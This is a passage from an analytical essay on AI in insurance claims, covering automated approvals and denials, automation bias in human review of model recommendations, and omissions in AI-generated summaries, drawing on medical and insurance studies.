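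Both statements could be true if fixed rules decline the claims. Lemonade said it made its promise because AI is "non-deterministic" and has shown biases across communities. A rule that declines a claim because the policy had lapsed is neither random nor AI in that sense. This is the most charitable reading and may well be right, but Lemonade hasn't published how many claims it refuses automatically or on what grounds. The distinction would also matter little to the customer, since no person considered the claim either way.

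Epsilon Theory, a financial commentary site, mocked the promise, saying a supervisor would simply reject claims instead. The promise does allow this, since it concerns who issues the refusal, and a supervisor could issue one without much thought.

### Agents and the exits

Vendors market newer products as extending automation to larger claims. Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026) reported in September that CLARA Analytics had launched what it calls "an end-to-end AI workforce" for complex casualty and workers' compensation claims. The vendor's description is not evidence that an insurer lets the product settle claims alone.

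PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* reports that Allianz Partners used AI agents to cut processing from days to minutes while humans still made the decisions. As described, this is augmentation, and it suggests that much of the time spent on a claim goes on work other than deciding it. Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026) reports that Edin Imsirovic of AM Best still finds agents mostly in low-stakes roles but expects that to change within a year.

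Agents could make the biggest difference when claims drop out of automated processing. In its Japanese blog *保険業界の羅針盤* ("compass for the insurance industry"), Cognizant points out that conventional automation stops at a missing document, a mismatched name or a misrouted claim, and that the customer then waits days or weeks instead of seconds. It proposes that agents resolve such exceptions themselves. An agent that asks a customer for a missing referral letter saves everyone time. But a mismatched name may be a typing error or a sign of fraud, and the claim leaves automated processing so that a person can find out which.

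An insurer that hands exceptions to an AI agent can remove the last person from a claim without changing its approval rules. Cognizant recommends training the system to recognise cases that need human judgement. The model would then decide which cases go to a person, and a manager can inspect a written limit of $2,000 much more easily than criteria the model has learned.

### Why automate approvals but not denials?

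Lemonade's promise reflects a common view that software may approve claims but only a person should refuse them. Some states have written a version of this rule into law for health insurance.

1. The insurer chose the system and can absorb a wrong approval. The claimant did not choose it and may not be able to absorb a wrong denial.
2. Audits can reveal wrong approvals, but wrong denials mostly stay hidden unless claimants object.
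3. A claimant whose claim is approved has received what they asked for, so they have little need of an individual explanation or a hearing.
4. Claims that the software does not approve go to a person, as they would have done without the software, so their owners are no worse off.

Suppose an insurer makes 6,000 automatic payments and 2% of them, or 120, are wrong. If each wrong payment is for $1,400 and none of the money was due, the insurer loses $168,000. Reviewing all 6,000 claims at $100 each would cost $600,000, so it makes sense to pay them automatically and audit a sample.

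Now suppose the insurer makes 6,000 automatic denials with the same error rate, wrongly refusing 120 people. If one in ten of them appeals, the insurer hears from 12, and the other 108 bear the loss themselves. Even if all 12 win, the insurer's records will show an error rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate.

The sums are the same in both cases. Reviewing every denial would cost $5,000 for each wrongful refusal corrected so, at least for small property claims, the argument has to rest on who bears the loss and whether anyone finds out about it, rather than on cost alone.

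The weakest premise is that claimants the system does not approve are no worse off. An insurer that automates its easy claims may also employ fewer people to handle the rest. Lemonade added 1.2 million customers between the third quarter of 2022 and the end of 2025, while its headcount fell by 6%. It also warns investors that its adjusters may be unable to keep up with the claims that are not automated. There is no evidence that its queues have lengthened, but any insurer that works this way runs that risk. Such a delay is itself an adverse decision, and if the fraud model is biased, the same groups of honest claimants will keep having to wait.

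The person who receives a diverted claim may also know why it was diverted. Lemonade's staff software shows alerts of suspicious activity and, where possible, a determination on coverage. A claim diverted because of a high fraud score therefore doesn't get quite the same review as it would have without the software.

Underpayment is the main problem with assuming that an approved claimant has got what they asked for. Suppose the image model misses $500 of damp drywall behind the cabinet and prices the repairs at $2,500. The insurer approves the claim and pays the owners $500 too little. If the system sends only denials to a person, nobody looks at this claim. A customer who submits a vet's bill has named a sum and will notice if the insurer pays less, but the owners of the kitchen may not know what drywall costs. An insurer could deal with most of this problem by treating any payment below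 the amount claimed as a partial denial, and by having a person check a sample of claims in which the claimant gave no figure.

The argument also assumes that wrong approvals stay at a tolerable level. Fraudsters can learn a fixed limit by trial and error, and once they know that claims under $2,000 go through, they will submit claims for $1,900. Insurers can respond by varying the checks or sending a random share of small claims to staff, although this delays some honest claims.

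Some denials seem to need no human judgement because they depend on one fact that the claimant can easily check and correct. If a policy ended in March and a pipe burst in May, a reviewer would add little and delay the decision. Even then, the record may be wrong, for instance because the insurer credited a premium to the wrong account, so the refusal should at least state the fact and offer a quick way to reach a person.

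The case for treating approvals and denials differently still holds, but only if the insurer sets a deadline for claims that leave the automated process and counts underpayments as denials.

### The same mistake on every claim

Software applies the same rules and numbers to every file, so a mistake in them affects every similar claim. Suppose the valuation model uses an old price for drywall and undervalues each of 6,000 kitchen repairs by $60. The owners lose $360,000 in total, but hardly any of them will argue over $60, so complaints won't reveal the problem. Insurers can often spot a poor adjuster by comparing their figures with those of colleagues, but when one model values every claim, there are no other figures to compare.

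Now suppose that human adjusters value the same claims, and that each valuation is equally likely to be $200 too high or $200 too low. Every owner gets a less accurate figure than the model would have given, but most of the errors cancel out across the group. The adjusters' total would typically be wrong by only about $15,500 ($200 × √6,000), much less than the error in the model's total.

Real adjusters do not err so evenly, because they work for the insurer and a bad training session can give a whole office the same wrong idea. They also miss opportunities to recover money. According to PYMNTS, a system at the reinsurer Swiss Re found hundreds that human adjusters had overlooked. Inconsistency is also unfair in itself, since two families with the same damage can receive different sums depending on who handled the claim.

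The insurer can correct the drywall error in all the affected claims at once. Staff can search for every claim valued with the old price, recalculate the payments and send each owner $60. An adjuster's occasional misjudgements are harder to correct because staff cannot find them with a similar search.

For this to work, the insurer has to store the inputs, the output, the model version and the thresholds in force for each claim. The stored output matters most with language models, which may give a different answer when someone runs the same file again. For agents, Coverager reports a similar test from AM Best's presentation, in which the insurer should be able to reconstruct what the agent did, stop it, and return the process to a safe state.

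Even if errors are traceable, they will keep repeating at companies that don't check for them. Humphreys found that 64 health insurers documented error analysis for their models and 20 did not, while 59 audited their models and 25 did not.

Bulk correction works best when the insurer owes customers money. Reclaiming overpayments from thousands of customers would be slow and unpopular, and many would have spent the money. Homeowners may have replaced a damp wall before anyone wants to inspect it again, and recalculating a claim can't undo the delay for a patient who needed a scan six months ago.

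For a vet's bill, repeated errors are probably better than inconsistent ones, provided that a person regularly checks a sample. This does not hold for the frozen pipe, where adjusters may disagree about how much heating is reasonable, but any of them can ask about the power cut on the second night. A rule that uses only thermostat readings will fail every household that lost power, so those households need a way to reach someone who can ask.

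## Decisions a person makes on a model's recommendation

Under augmentation, the insurer relies on a person to notice when the model's proposal is wrong. On the burst pipe claim, the adjuster might see a repair estimate of $3,000, a proposed payment of $1,400 and a button marked "approve". Most of the evidence on how often people notice mistakes comes from medicine, where researchers have begun to give doctors wrong advice on purpose.

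### Trials with wrong advice

In a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model. Half got sound recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) designed the trial, described in *Trust or Verify?*, to measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians scored 84.9% on average with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice.

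Those averages cover all six cases, but both groups received sound advice in three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the flawed cases was about 24 points rather than 12. Every physician had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. The course may have helped, as the trial had no untrained group for comparison, but it clearly wasn't enough to prevent the loss.

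In a second study, the errors were the model's own. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered questions alone, saw a model's answers with cited sources, and then kept or revised their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

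The citations had a lot to do with whether physicians kept an initially correct answer when the model was wrong. Physicians who saw no support for the model in the citations kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a citation supported it did so in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the convincing citations weren't assigned at random. Still, it's easy to imagine an adjuster giving way to a wrong coverage opinion because a policy clause appears beside it.

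*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists were harmed by adopting a model's wrong advice in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. The rate is low mostly because the model was wrong in only 120 observations. Pathologists were harmed in about one in ten of those.

No comparable trial of insurance adjusters seems to exist. For *Creative Uses of AI Systems and their Explanations* (2022), researchers observed and interviewed four claims handlers and a case manager at a Swiss insurer, who used a model that classified household and car claims. A study of five people can show how staff use such a tool, but it is too small to measure how often they catch its mistakes.

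Taylor (2026), in the journalistic article *You Know Who Really Hates AI?*, reports that 98% of claims adjusters' reviews mentioning AI on the job site Glassdoor were critical of it. Ahmad Jackson, a former adjuster at a large insurer, told her that AI misrouted claims and put false statements into claim summaries, some of which he unknowingly passed on to claimants and their lawyers. People who bring up AI in a review of their employer are probably unhappier with it than most, so the 98% figure is weak evidence of how often the tools fail. Jackson's account does, however, describe an adjuster missing a model's errors in ordinary work.

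### How a recommendation changes a decision

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure a person sees. Suppose the screen shows the $2,500 estimate that left out the damp drywall. The adjuster finds the drywall and raises the estimate to $2,700. This counts as an override, but the owners are still $300 short.

A person with automation bias accepts a model's answer despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the images in front of them and a suggested rating for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy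 fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. If adjusters respond the same way, an insurer that assigns small water claims to junior adjusters is giving the model's recommendations to the people least likely to correct them.

Software can also make it normal to accept a recommendation. Participants in *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI, often didn't feel they were choosing whether to accept a suggestion that had already appeared in the text. One called the suggestions "more like a default". The stakes were low in that task, but a payment screen with $1,400 already filled in works in much the same way.

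Rejecting a model's recommendation also usually takes more effort than accepting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type in the right one. The second group let more errors through but rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%, a difference that disappeared in the fuller statistical model).

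An insurer that requires written reasons only when staff override the model should expect fewer overrides, both good and bad. If the model tends to recommend paying too little, the good overrides it loses would have increased payments to claimants. Asking for a short reason for every decision would at least make accepting a recommendation take as much effort as overriding it, but it would slow down every claim.

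A heavy workload also makes people more likely to defer to a recommendation. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work that found stronger anchoring when people had less time to decide, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to check. A claims examiner with a target of forty recommendations an hour has 90 seconds for each. That is enough time to compare an invoice with a payment, but not to find out whether the owners had left the heating on. Taylor cites official data showing that employment in the sector fell 21% in the year to May 2026. If the number of claims hasn't fallen as well, the remaining adjusters have less time for each.

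### What a reviewer can add

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone but did 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g) worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. For decisions among fixed options, such as approve or deny, the shortfall was 0.27.

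Vaccaro and colleagues found that the effect of combining people and AI depended heavily on which was better at the task. Adding the AI improved on people's performance by an effect size of 0.46 where people were better, while adding people worsened the AI's performance by 0.54 where the AI was better. One research team ran the same design on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the combination 69%. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to ignore the model.

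These experiments dated from 2020 to 2023 and mostly predate generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but again did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the comparison with the better performer, and AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction, with limited human checking.

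Physician trials have had similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, in which physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

Insurers still have reason to keep the adjuster despite these results. A written case gives the doctor and the model much the same information, so the doctor can add only better reasoning. An adjuster can also find evidence that isn't in the file by phoning the owners, hearing about the power cut, or asking a contractor to lift a floorboard. This may be the best reason for having a person there. An adjuster who only rereads the photographs and the form is much closer to the position of the doctors in these trials.

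Reviewers also catch some kinds of error far more easily than others. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the definitions. An adjuster would probably notice a $30,000 estimate for a kitchen floor, but a misapplied rot exclusion in a fluent paragraph is much easier to miss.

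The time a reviewer has also matters. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 clinicians worked with a model on diagnostic cases and spent more than ten minutes on each. Their results are weak evidence of how a reviewer with 90 seconds would perform.

A reviewer also needs some sign of when the model is unreliable, since nobody can investigate every recommendation thoroughly. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw two cues: the model's general accuracy on a standard test, and a rating with a traffic light for each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial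 can't separate the effects of the two cues.

The ratings for each case came from three other language models of different families, whereas the misleading citations in Chanda and colleagues' study came from the same system as the answers. An insurer would probably do better to draw its warnings from a separate source, such as a second model or a list of situations where past recommendations were wrong.

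### A thousand recommendations

Suppose a model makes recommendations on 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 30% of the wrong recommendations and wrongly changes 3% of the 900 right ones. This removes 30 errors and adds 27, so the total falls from 100 to 97. The reviewer has agreed with the model on 94.3% of the claims.

If the reviewer catches 60% instead, 67 errors remain. At $100 per review, the figure used earlier, each error removed then costs about $3,000, compared with about $33,000 in the first case.

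| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| Catches 30%, spoils 3% | 30 | 27 | 97 | 94.3% |
| Catches 60%, spoils 3% | 60 | 27 | 67 | 91.3% |
| Changes 57 claims, all wrong | 57 | 0 | 43 | 94.3% |
| Changes 57 claims, all right | 0 | 57 | 157 | 94.3% |

Three of these reviewers agree with the model 94.3% of the time, but one is excellent and leaves 43 errors, one is nearly useless and leaves 97, and one is harmful and leaves 157. To tell them apart, someone has to establish the right answer for a sample of claims, including some on which the reviewer and the model agreed.

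Campagner et al. (2026) also found, in four medical studies with 330 clinicians and 15,000 decisions, that clinicians' answers matched the AI's up to 81% of the time, but how appropriately they relied on it varied.

In general, if $E$ recommendations are wrong and $R$ are right, a reviewer who catches a share $c$ of the wrong ones and spoils a share $s$ of the right ones leaves

$$E(1-c) + Rs$$

errors. Review therefore reduces errors only if $c/s$ is greater than $R/E$. In the example $R/E$ is 9, so a reviewer who spoils 3% has to catch more than 27% just to break even.

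The test is harder to pass when the model is more accurate. If only 20 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, $R/E$ is 49, and a reviewer who still spoils 3% of the correct ones can't reduce the total number of errors, even by catching all 20. Catching 60% would correct 12 errors and add about 29, leaving 37 instead of 20. The insurer then needs either a reviewer who overrides the model less often or a way to send only the doubtful claims for review.

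A target for overrides won't solve this. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelance workers to categorise images with AI recommendations, and told some of them that the person evaluating their work would see how often they switched to the AI's answer. Those workers switched less often (26.2% of cases, against 30.5% for the others) because they wanted to look confident in their own judgement, and they were less accurate (76.4% against 79.1%). Adjusters whose manager expects a 10% override rate can easily meet it by overriding correct recommendations.

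The totals also don't show which errors the reviewer catches. Suppose half of the 100 wrong recommendations are too high and half are too low. A reviewer who catches 25 overpayments and 5 underpayments has the same 30% catch rate as one who catches 15 of each, but leaves 45 claims underpaid instead of 35.

### From clinics to claims departments

The medical results carry over best to utilization review, where nurses and doctors read records and apply clinical criteria. They carry over less well to a claim for a burst pipe, and the differences between that claim and a medical decision would not all change the results in the same direction.

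The trials included deliberate errors in three cases out of six, but an insurer would hardly use a model that was wrong half the time. Reviewers have less reason to stay alert when errors are rare, so the trials may understate the problem. An adjuster who has approved 200 sound recommendations in a row probably reads the next one less carefully. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recruiters who worked with a lower-quality model learned to use it better and improved their performance.

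On the other hand, most adjusters can gather evidence, whereas a physician given a written case has only the text. Adjusters who deal with claimants also hear from some of the people whose claims the model got wrong. Both could make adjusters better at catching errors than the doctors in these trials.

Adjusters also have different incentives from doctors, because an adjuster's employer saves money on a false denial, while a doctor gains nothing from a wrong diagnosis. An adjuster might therefore question a generous recommendation more closely than a low one, and trials of diagnosis would not reveal that. The trials also don't cover questions without a clear right answer, such as how much heating counts as reasonable care.

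Even within medicine, the laboratory findings don't always appear in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics where physicians who had the chatbot's help wrote notes indistinguishable from those of physicians who didn't. This is evidence that the physicians didn't copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but it doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

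Wrong recommendations plausibly pull adjusters towards wrong decisions too, but nobody has measured by how much. Insurers have the data to measure this, and shouldn't assume that adjusters catch wrong recommendations as often as radiologists do.

### Where augmentation meets automation

An examiner who receives a list of fifty proposed payments, with a button that approves them all, may read every line or may glance at the total and click. Both count as augmentation, but an examiner who only glances at the total makes at most one decision, about whether the batch looks normal, and none about any single claim. If the batch consists of denials, as in the lawsuit over Cigna's algorithm, people can be refused payment without an examiner having judged their claims.

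Default acceptance, such as the 24-hour veto described earlier, is a step closer to automation, because in a busy week more claims are paid without review instead of waiting longer. An insurer can tell whether it has such a system by checking whether claims are paid without review when the reviewer is off sick.

A newer version of the problem arises when a chain of AI agents works on a claim before a person decides it. In July 2025, Allianz launched such a system in Australia for people whose food spoils when a storm cuts the power. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* uses the example of Laura, a customer who claims A$250 after 20 hours without electricity. A planner agent starts the work and a cyber agent oversees data security. Four more agents check that her policy covers spoilage, confirm that the weather matches her account, look for fraud and calculate the payment.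 An audit agent then reviews the process and writes a summary. In less than five minutes, the claim reaches a member of staff, who makes the payment decision.

Allianz says that "payout decisions are never automated", and under the NAIC's definitions the system counts as augmentation. How much the person contributes depends on whether they read the policy and the claim or only the summary. If the coverage agent misreads an exclusion, the summary may repeat the mistake as fact.

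Errors also accumulate along a chain. If each of the four checking agents were right 98% of the time, independently of the others, all four would be right on about 92% of claims. The reviewer would be the last person who could catch the errors in the other 8%.

The volume of claims makes this harder, since the system is meant for the days after a storm, when thousands of people may claim at once. At one minute each, 3,000 approvals would take 50 hours of staff time. Staff would be under considerable pressure to approve claims in batches, though there's no evidence that Allianz does so.

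Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* describes the safeguards in more detail. Potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers, staff are trained to challenge recommendations, and managers compare the AI's outputs with actual outcomes. Sending potential rejections to experienced handlers puts skilled people where a mistake would hurt the customer most. The comparison is less useful, because if staff accept almost every recommendation, the outcomes will match the outputs even when the outputs are wrong. Neither account gives the share of recommendations that staff change or the time they spend on each.

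By contrast, the company processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025 with no person involved. A claim for spoiled food doesn't obviously call for more judgement than one for a vet's bill, so the approval step in Australia may do more to reassure customers than to catch errors. Reassurance could still justify the step, particularly while the system is new. In April, Allianz Australia (2026) described the system as piloted in the country. But the approval step shouldn't count as evidence that someone has examined each claim.

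Whether an approval like this satisfies European and UK limits on solely automated decisions is a separate legal question. In practice, a decision is automated if the reviewer sees only the recommendation or has no time to look at anything else.

### Designs that might preserve judgement

The most intuitive safeguard is to have the adjuster decide before seeing the recommendation. Everett and colleagues compared this order with the reverse among clinicians. Those who gave their own opinion first scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, which was not significantly different from 82%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher.

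This isn't strong evidence against judging first, because the trial included no deliberate errors and the model alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures), so moving closer to the model's answer usually helped. Chanda and colleagues' results are more worrying. Their physicians all committed to an answer before seeing the model's, but still gave up correct answers in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support the model's error.

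When adjusters record their own judgement before seeing the model's recommendation, the insurer can later check which changes of mind were improvements. This takes longer, so it suits a sample of claims, or proposed denials, better than every claim. The insurer should also withhold the adjuster's view from the model until the model has finished its analysis. Otherwise the model may repeat that view, and the adjuster could mistake the repetition for independent support. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI's analysis was meant to be independent but showed signs of relying on the clinician's answer, despite instructions not to. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) raises the same concern.

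Evidence is mixed on whether explanations improve decisions made with AI. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased model lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations based on the images did not significantly reduce that loss. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect from explanations, while the 2026 one found that AI assistance produced larger gains over people working alone when the AI explained its answer. These results are compatible if explanations mainly make people more willing to accept an answer, which helps as long as the answer is usually right.

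The choice of reviewer may matter more than the design of the screen. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. A small bonus for the best performers made no difference. On this evidence, the disgruntled adjusters in Taylor's article might be good reviewers if they had enough time.

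Another option is to withhold the recommendation in some cases. *From model failure to system harm* mentions a strategy of this kind that reduced automation bias. An insurer could hide the recommendation whenever the model had performed poorly on similar claims, so the adjuster would have to start from the evidence.

Dividing the work leaves the most judgement to the person, because the person and the model answer different questions. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis tested a fixed division, and their average gain wasn't statistically significant. In the 2026 data, combinations that split the task did better than those that didn't, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the person and the model. Vaccaro and colleagues call this comparison exploratory, because the studies that divided the work may differ in other ways. Dividing the work suits the burst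 pipe claim fairly well, because the model can price the cabinet and the drywall while the adjuster phones the owners and decides, without seeing a draft answer, whether they took reasonable care.

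## Models that inform but do not recommend

Under support, adjusters see no proposed answer and have to reach their own. The software still affects which facts they see, in what order and in how much detail. Gaffney reported that this was the main use of claims models among car insurers, with 96 companies using them as an information resource for adjusters and 58 using them to assign claims.

### How information steers a decision

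A language model often works from only part of a file, because a search step first selects the pages that look most relevant. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built a tool like this for debt cases in Los Angeles. The case files averaged about 55 pages, and each search returned either 4 or 10 of them. Searches rarely missed a relevant page during development. But a similar search of the burst pipe policy could return the rot exclusion without the exception for hidden rot if the exception is on the next page. The adjuster may then refuse to pay for the floorboards, even though the text shown is accurate.

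A summary leaves things out by design. For the knee scan, "patient completed three of six weeks of physiotherapy" is true, but a nurse who reads only that line has no reason to ask about the locking knee. Summaries can also change the tone. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four language models summarise news interviews and product reviews. The tone shifted between positive, neutral and negative in 21.86% of cases, and 5.94% of summaries favoured the opening of the text. The models were small or old, and the researchers assumed, without testing, that such changes affect readers.

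The order of a queue can also delay some claims without anyone proposing it. Suppose 30 claims arrive each day, a team can decide 25, and a model lists the simplest first. The five hardest are left over each day, and the next morning's simpler claims go above them. After ten working days, 50 households are waiting.

Image models steer attention in a similar way. The homeowners with the burst pipe might send twelve photographs, and the model might outline damage in three. An adjuster in a hurry will study those three and assume the other nine show no damage, even though one shows damp drywall.

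A measurement can change the payment directly. If the model measures a 100-square-foot area of ruined floor as 80, the estimate falls $180 short at $9 a square foot. The adjuster can check the $9 against a price list from the office, but probably has to visit the property to check the area.

### Five borderline cases

The table applies the NAIC's wording to five common designs.

| Design | Level | What would change the level |
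|---|---|---|
| A fraud score shown as 0.3 | Support | Augmentation if the screen also suggests a referral |
| The same score in red with the word "refer" | Augmentation | Support without the colour and the word; automation if a high score freezes the payment |
| A summary of a medical file | Support | Augmentation if it adds "criteria not met" |
| A repair estimate filled in from photographs | Augmentation | Support if it shows only measurements; automation if nobody reviews it before payment |
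| A drafted denial letter awaiting a coverage decision | Augmentation | Support if drafting starts after the adjuster decides; automation if the letter goes out unless someone stops it |

A model score of 0.3 does not by itself recommend an action. But if the claims manual requires adjusters to refer every claim above 0.2, the score works as an instruction. Judged by the model's output alone, this is still support, but judged by the whole process, it is augmentation. The second reading seems better, since otherwise an insurer could change the label from augmentation to support by moving the word "refer" from the screen to the manual.

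A score shown in red with the word "refer" is augmentation, because the word names an action. According to Gaffney, most of the home insurers' models for referring suspicious claims counted as augmentation. A red score without the word is harder to classify. The colour names no action, so the score is support under the survey's wording. But someone chose the threshold at which the score turns red, and that comes close to "advises" in version 5.0 of the NAIC's supplement.

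Once software arranges a medical summary around the insurer's criteria, people disagree about whether it only informs. "Physiotherapy: 3 of 6 weeks" is a fact, but a red cross beside it is close to a recommendation. Even a plain list of facts can contain judgements. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues, 2026) proposes 36 items for a language model to extract from injury claims, one of which rates the claimant's cooperation from "excellent" to "adversarial". That rating is an opinion about the claimant, but it still counts as support under the NAIC's wording because it proposes no decision or action.

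Home insurers classed over 60% of their models for estimating losses from images as support. Some of these models may have shown only measurements. In other cases, insurers may have reasoned that the estimate only informs the decision about payment. That argument is weak once the insurer has accepted coverage, because the payment is then calculated from the estimate mostly by arithmetic. A model that proposes a $3,000 estimate, for example, has also largely proposed the $1,400 payment that results from it.

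If software drafts a denial letter before anyone has decided the claim, and drafts no approval letter alongside it, the draft suggests an answer. With Voltaire, the drafting product described in Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), the adjuster first supplies the insurer's position and the reasons for it, and the software then assembles the policy language. For the coverage decision, this can fairly be called support. A sceptic could reply that an adjuster's first view is often tentative, and that seeing it in a finished letter makes it harder to abandon. An insurer could avoid this problem by letting the software draft only after the adjuster has recorded a decision.

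### Is support the least risky level?

There is a decent case that a model leaves more judgement to the adjuster when it informs but does not recommend. The adjuster has to work out an answer, with no proposed payment to anchor on and no "approve" button to press. A wrong fact on the screen affects the claim only if the adjuster doesn't find the right one elsewhere, and the adjuster can still read the file or phone the claimant.

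People also miss things without software. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases where the Los Angeles court had granted default judgment, a ruling for the creditor when the debtor does not respond, and found that 4% should have failed outright and 10% should have ended in a smaller award. Human summaries are not always better than AI ones. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated the AI's summary of a patient record above the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases, and one of the clinicians' summaries had a significant omission.

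The objection to models that inform but do not recommend is that their errors are the hardest to see. When a summary omits a fact, the adjuster sees nothing to disagree with, whereas a wrong recommendation appears on the screen, where the adjuster can disagree with it and a manager can count the disagreements.

The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a tool that summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. Open Rights Group, a campaign group, argues that unless the official goes back to the interview, the tool has in effect determined which information informs the decision. EIN, an immigration law website, reports a legal opinion that such tools may "filter out" crucial information, and that the Home Office does not show their output to asylum seekers. The person best placed to notice an omission therefore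 never sees the summary. In an insurance claim for a burst pipe, the homeowner would likewise be the one to notice if a summary of their phone call left out a power cut they had mentioned.

Suppose summaries omit something important in 250 of 1,000 claims, and the missing fact would have changed the outcome in one in twenty of those. If adjusters open the full file a fifth of the time, and always find the fact when they do, they will decide about 10 claims wrongly. Because the summaries make no recommendation, the insurer has no overrides to count, and these claims appear in its records as ordinary human decisions. If the claimants appeal and the second reviewer reads the same summary, the appeals will probably fail for the same reason.

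If adjusters open the file 90% of the time instead, only about one claim goes wrong. Support is therefore low-risk when adjusters use the summary to find their way around the file, but not when they read the summary instead of the file.

### Errors in summaries

Recent evaluations mostly find more omissions than inventions, but the rates depend heavily on how the evaluators looked for errors. In Williams, Bains and colleagues' *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), GPT-4 summarised 100 emergency visits, and 47% of the summaries omitted relevant information while 42% contained inventions. In 15 instances the model had filled in words missing from redacted notes, which would not happen with a complete file.

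In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) analysed ten physicians' written comments on 147 summaries from a tool built into a hospital's record system. They counted 46 complaints of missing information but only 5 of inventions or errors. One summary didn't mention that a patient was having tests for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note the tool had summarised. Because the physicians wrote down only what they noticed, they may well have missed other omissions. The tool ran on the original GPT-4, which could take in only a few notes at a time.

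Invented details were much rarer in a pilot that Stanford University (2026) describes, in which a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafted summaries of hospital stays. Physicians gave safety feedback on 100 drafts, and TechTarget reports that they found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and invented details in 2%. They rated about 88% as having no potential for harm. According to epocrates, many of the missing items were events after the overnight draft, test results stored outside the notes, or details the model had not treated as important. Only the last is a failure of summarising. The other two would also occur in claims whenever a contractor's report arrives late or is stored in another system.

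*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reported a far higher figure for the same model by searching for omissions. For each of 25 summaries, the software listed ten sentences from the patient's notes that seemed important but were missing, and two clinicians independently judged every sentence. In 24 of the 25 summaries, both clinicians confirmed at least one omission.

The clinicians often disagreed about what mattered, though. Of the 250 sentences, 141 were confirmed by at least one clinician but only 71 by both. They had not treated the patients, and the lists included no decoys to test how readily they would confirm a sentence. The two studies also differed in how the model wrote its summaries. Even so, the gap between 25% and 24 out of 25 suggests that readers overlook many omissions until someone points them out.

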